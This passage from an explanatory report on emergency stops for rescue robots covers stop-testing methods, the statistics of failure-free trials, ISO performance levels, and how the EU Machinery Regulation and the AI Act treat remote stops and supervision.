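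The team should simulate a frozen computer by pausing the planning program rather than closing it, because a program that closes normally may send the motors a stop command. The team should also freeze the operator's screen and the microcontroller on the stop board. Athena's wired buttons should pass with the microcontroller frozen, but its remote stop might not. If a robot needs power to balance, the team should secure it in a harness for this test.

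A robot that passes a stopping test on flat ground can fail completely on a slope. The robot in the earlier stopping-distance example would not stop at all on a 15-degree downhill slope. A robot should also stay stopped on the slope for as long as rescuers might need to reach it, since if it relies on battery power to hold its position, the battery may run down.

With several robots, the stopping time that matters is the time until the last one halts. The chance that at least one fails to stop also rises with the number of robots. If each robot independently fails to respond to 0.3% of stop commands, a command to ten robots leaves at least one moving about 3% of the time.

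For all six tests, the team should report the longest stopping distance as well as the average, because the robot is most likely to hit someone when it travels farthest before stopping. It should count false stops separately and report them per hour of driving.

### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a stop fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. If the trials are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual upper limit on *p*, with 95% confidence, is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

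*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

If the true failure rate were above 0.3%, 1,000 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. One failure in 1,000 trials raises that upper limit from 0.3% to about 0.47%. If the team then repairs the fault, it should restart its count, because the earlier trials tested the unrepaired stop.

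The limit applies only to the conditions of the test. The Airspeeder crew tested their kill switch successfully before the flight in which it failed. One success shows very little about the failure rate, and this test took place before the drone had flown out of control. A thousand presses in one corridor give a good estimate of the failure rate there, but almost no information about the rate in another building.

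Fabian and colleagues describe Athena's remote stop as reliable after 1,000 trials in each of five settings, but they do not report how many trials failed. Even if none did, the 0.3% limit would apply only to restoring power in those settings, at 3 or 12 metres. It would not apply to stopping a moving robot in rubble.

A thousand trials take more than eight hours at one every 30 seconds, and a thousand full-speed stops would wear out the tracks. A sensible compromise is to have a computer run thousands of stops with the tracks off the ground, then make about 60 driving stops in each important condition. The stops off the ground test the electronics and radio thoroughly, and the driving stops can reveal a braking problem that occurs in more than about one stop in 20.

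### The reliability that factories expect

ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, defines five performance levels for safety functions, from *a* to *e*. Each level covers a range of average rates of dangerous failures, which are faults that could keep the function from working when needed.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average running time between them |
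|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| *b* | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 330,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| *c* | 1 in 330,000 to 1 in 1 million | 38 to 114 years |
| *d* | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| *e* | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Designers choose the level based on how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often or how long people are exposed to it, and whether they could avoid the harm. A heavy robot that works for hours beside a trapped person scores worst on all three, so it needs level *e*. ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, requires at least level *c*.

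These rates are per hour, while a trial count gives a rate per use. To compare them, suppose that dangerous faults arise at a rate of *λ* per hour, that nobody notices them until the next test, and that the team tests the stop every *τ* hours. The chance that the stop is broken at a random moment is then roughly:

*P* = *λτ*/2

At the weakest end of level *d*, with a test every eight hours, *P* is 1 in 250,000. A team would need about 750,000 trials without a failure to support that figure. At one trial every 30 seconds, day and night, that would take more than eight months. A thousand trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 333.

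Engineers therefore calculate a performance level from the failure rates of the components, the share of faults that the circuit detects by itself, and the circuit's structure, rather than testing for it by pressing a button many times. At the higher levels, one fault normally must not disable the stop, so designers usually provide two separate ways to cut the power. Athena's remote stop probably wouldn't meet the higher levels, because it depends on a single microcontroller.

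The formula also shows why a quick test before each mission is worthwhile. Testing every eight hours instead of once a month makes a hidden fault about 90 times less likely to be present when someone presses the button.

Even a high performance level covers only faults in the equipment. In a collapsed building, concrete can also block the radio, or the operator can fail to notice a casualty. A service therefore needs both the calculation, for rare faults, and the six tests, for the conditions the robot will meet.

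### Standards for stops, radios and rescue robots

ISO 13850 requires the emergency stop to override every other function in every operating mode. The red button on a wireless transmitter does nothing when the transmitter is switched off, so the standard also calls for a way to prevent people from confusing working and inactive buttons, such as a button that lights up only when it works. At least one working button must also stay permanently on the machine. The last two rules suit a disaster site, where a rescuer may grab whichever transmitter is nearest.

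IEC 62745 covers wireless controls for machinery, both radio and infrared. It addresses how to stop a machine automatically when valid signals cease and how to ensure that a transmitter controls only the intended machine. Both matter for rescue robots, but compliance cannot guarantee that a signal will reach a robot in a particular void.

The closest thing to a standard for rescue robots is a set of test methods that NIST developed with emergency responders and a committee of ASTM International, a standards organisation. NIST's *Response Robots* (2010) lists safety among the responders' requirements, but safety was not a test category at the March 2010 exercise it describes. The categories were logistics, mobility, manipulation, sensors, radio, energy, human-system interaction and mapping.

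The event was at Disaster City, which later hosted DARPA's triage final, and the tests included steep inclines, stairs, confined spaces and radio contact without a line of sight. A service that already uses these courses could press the stop at the end of every run, which would give it hundreds of results under comparable conditions with very little extra work.

### Which robots the EU's new rules cover

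The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines that companies sell or put into service in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces an older directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

Fire and rescue robots are not on its list of exclusions, but several related machines are:

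- machines specially designed for the military or police, which could include a bomb-disposal robot;
- machines for nuclear sites, if complying with the regulation could undermine nuclear safety;
- means of transport by air, which probably covers most drones but not machinery mounted on them;
- research machines made for temporary use in laboratories.

The laboratory exclusion might cover a robot like Athena during experiments, but it would be hard to rely on once the robot joined a real search. A fire service that builds a robot for its own use counts as the manufacturer, so the rules apply even if it never sells the robot.

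### What the regulation requires of the stop

The regulation treats driving separately from other movements, so the general emergency stop rules apply to a moving arm. The stop must be available at all times, act as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and stay in force until someone deliberately releases it. Where necessary, it must also trigger or allow protective movements, which would support designing the arm to ease off a trapped person before it holds still.

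Those general rules do not apply to travelling. Instead, a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately in four situations:

1. The driver loses control.
2. The machine receives a stop signal.
3. The machine detects a fault in a part that safety depends on.
4. No "validation signal" arrives within a specified time.

The validation signal is in effect a heartbeat. The regulation lets the manufacturer choose the timeout, so a robot could technically comply with one that is far too long for use near a casualty. Other clauses limit that choice by requiring that a lost or restored connection not create a hazard, start the machine unexpectedly or make it drop what it is holding. DARPA's receiver lets a robot keep driving after it loses the link, and a design like that would be hard to justify for a remote-controlled robot near people.

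The regulation also requires brakes that are safe at every speed and on every surface and slope the manufacturer allows, so the slope test also helps check compliance. If a robot can't stop on a 30-degree staircase, the manufacturer has to improve the robot or exclude such staircases from its permitted use.

### When nobody is supervising

Different rules apply when the robot drives itself. The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as having a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without constant interaction with an operator. Such machinery must either work inside a protected enclosure or detect people, animals and obstacles that matter for safety, or do both. Nobody can fence off a collapsed building, so a rescue robot would have to rely on detection. The European Union sets no minimum success rate for detection, although current detectors are poor at finding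 people who are lying down.

Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person watch it from a distance and start it, stop it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor may give no other commands. The machine must send a complete and accurate view of its movements and warn the supervisor of dangers that need attention. It must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

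It is unclear how this applies to a robot behind a concrete wall. The regulation describes supervision as "non permanent", so the supervisor doesn't have to watch all the time. But a supervisory function that can't send a picture or receive a command is hard to call active. A strict reading would make it illegal for a robot to search beyond radio range the way Team CoSTAR's robots did. On a looser reading, the system would only need to be switched on. The strict reading is safer near possible casualties, while the looser one could make sense in a corridor that rescuers have already cleared.

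Another clause could make a remote stop less useful. It allows the supervisor's commands, including the stop, only when the machine's protective devices are working and the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or by camera. In the mine tests, the picture disappeared about 50 metres before the control link did. A manufacturer that applied the clause literally would disable the supervisor's stop along that stretch, where the robot would most need stopping.

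Lawmakers probably had remote starts and movements in mind, since stopping a robot when the operator can't see it usually seems no worse than letting it keep running. Manufacturers can reduce the problem by giving the operator a separate emergency stop that works without the picture, and by making the robot stop automatically when the picture fails.

A robot that is partly driven by hand, like the RoboScout team's robots, would have to meet both sets of rules. Testers should therefore repeat the stop tests in each mode and while the robot switches between them.

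### The AI Act's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system and interrupt it, for example with a stop button that brings it to a halt in a safe state. In a rescue robot, the high-risk system might be the learned software that detects people and triggers a protective stop.

As of late 2026, that duty does not apply directly to machinery. An EU amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the products that must follow the Act's high-risk rules directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

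Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that this leaves a two-year gap. In its example, a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a person, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the software was at fault. The article says the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's duties on matters such as data and bias.

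That criticism is partly right. The Machinery Regulation lacks the AI Act's detailed rules on training data, but it does require machines whose behaviour can evolve to stay within their defined task and space, and to keep data for a year on safety decisions made by software. Leaving machinery directly under the AI Act would not have brought the high-risk duties into force any sooner, because the same amendment postponed them to August 2028 for products that remain directly under the Act.

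EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, and that the result depends on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, the ordinary requirements on stopping, lost connections and control faults will still apply from January 2027. These matter more for the emergency stop than Article 14 does, because they cover the radio and brakes as well as the AI.

### The accident record

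Official statistics are unlikely to show how many people rescue and firefighting robots have injured. The draft minutes of an expert meeting held by the European Commission (2026) describe problems with accident data for machinery in general, including inconsistent national figures, limited detail and different ways of reporting. Injuries from rescue robots are harder still to count, because statistics on accidents at work would not normally include a casualty hurt by a robot, and a doctor might be unable to tell a crush injury caused by a robot from one caused by the building.

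The investigations of mining deaths and the Airspeeder crash show how a remote stop can fail, but they give no injury rate for rescue robots. A record without injuries would not prove much, because these robots have spent so little time close to survivors. The snake robots in Venezuela, for example, found no survivors. By the same calculation used for stop trials, 1,000 hours near people without an injury would still be compatible with a rate of one injury every 333 hours.

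Rescue services could learn more from events that hurt nobody. After each mission, they should record how long the robot spent near people, how close it came, what triggered each stop, and any time someone pressed the stop button and the robot kept moving. These records are useful because the regulation requires the Commission to consider serious "close calls" as well as accidents when it decides which machines need stricter checks.
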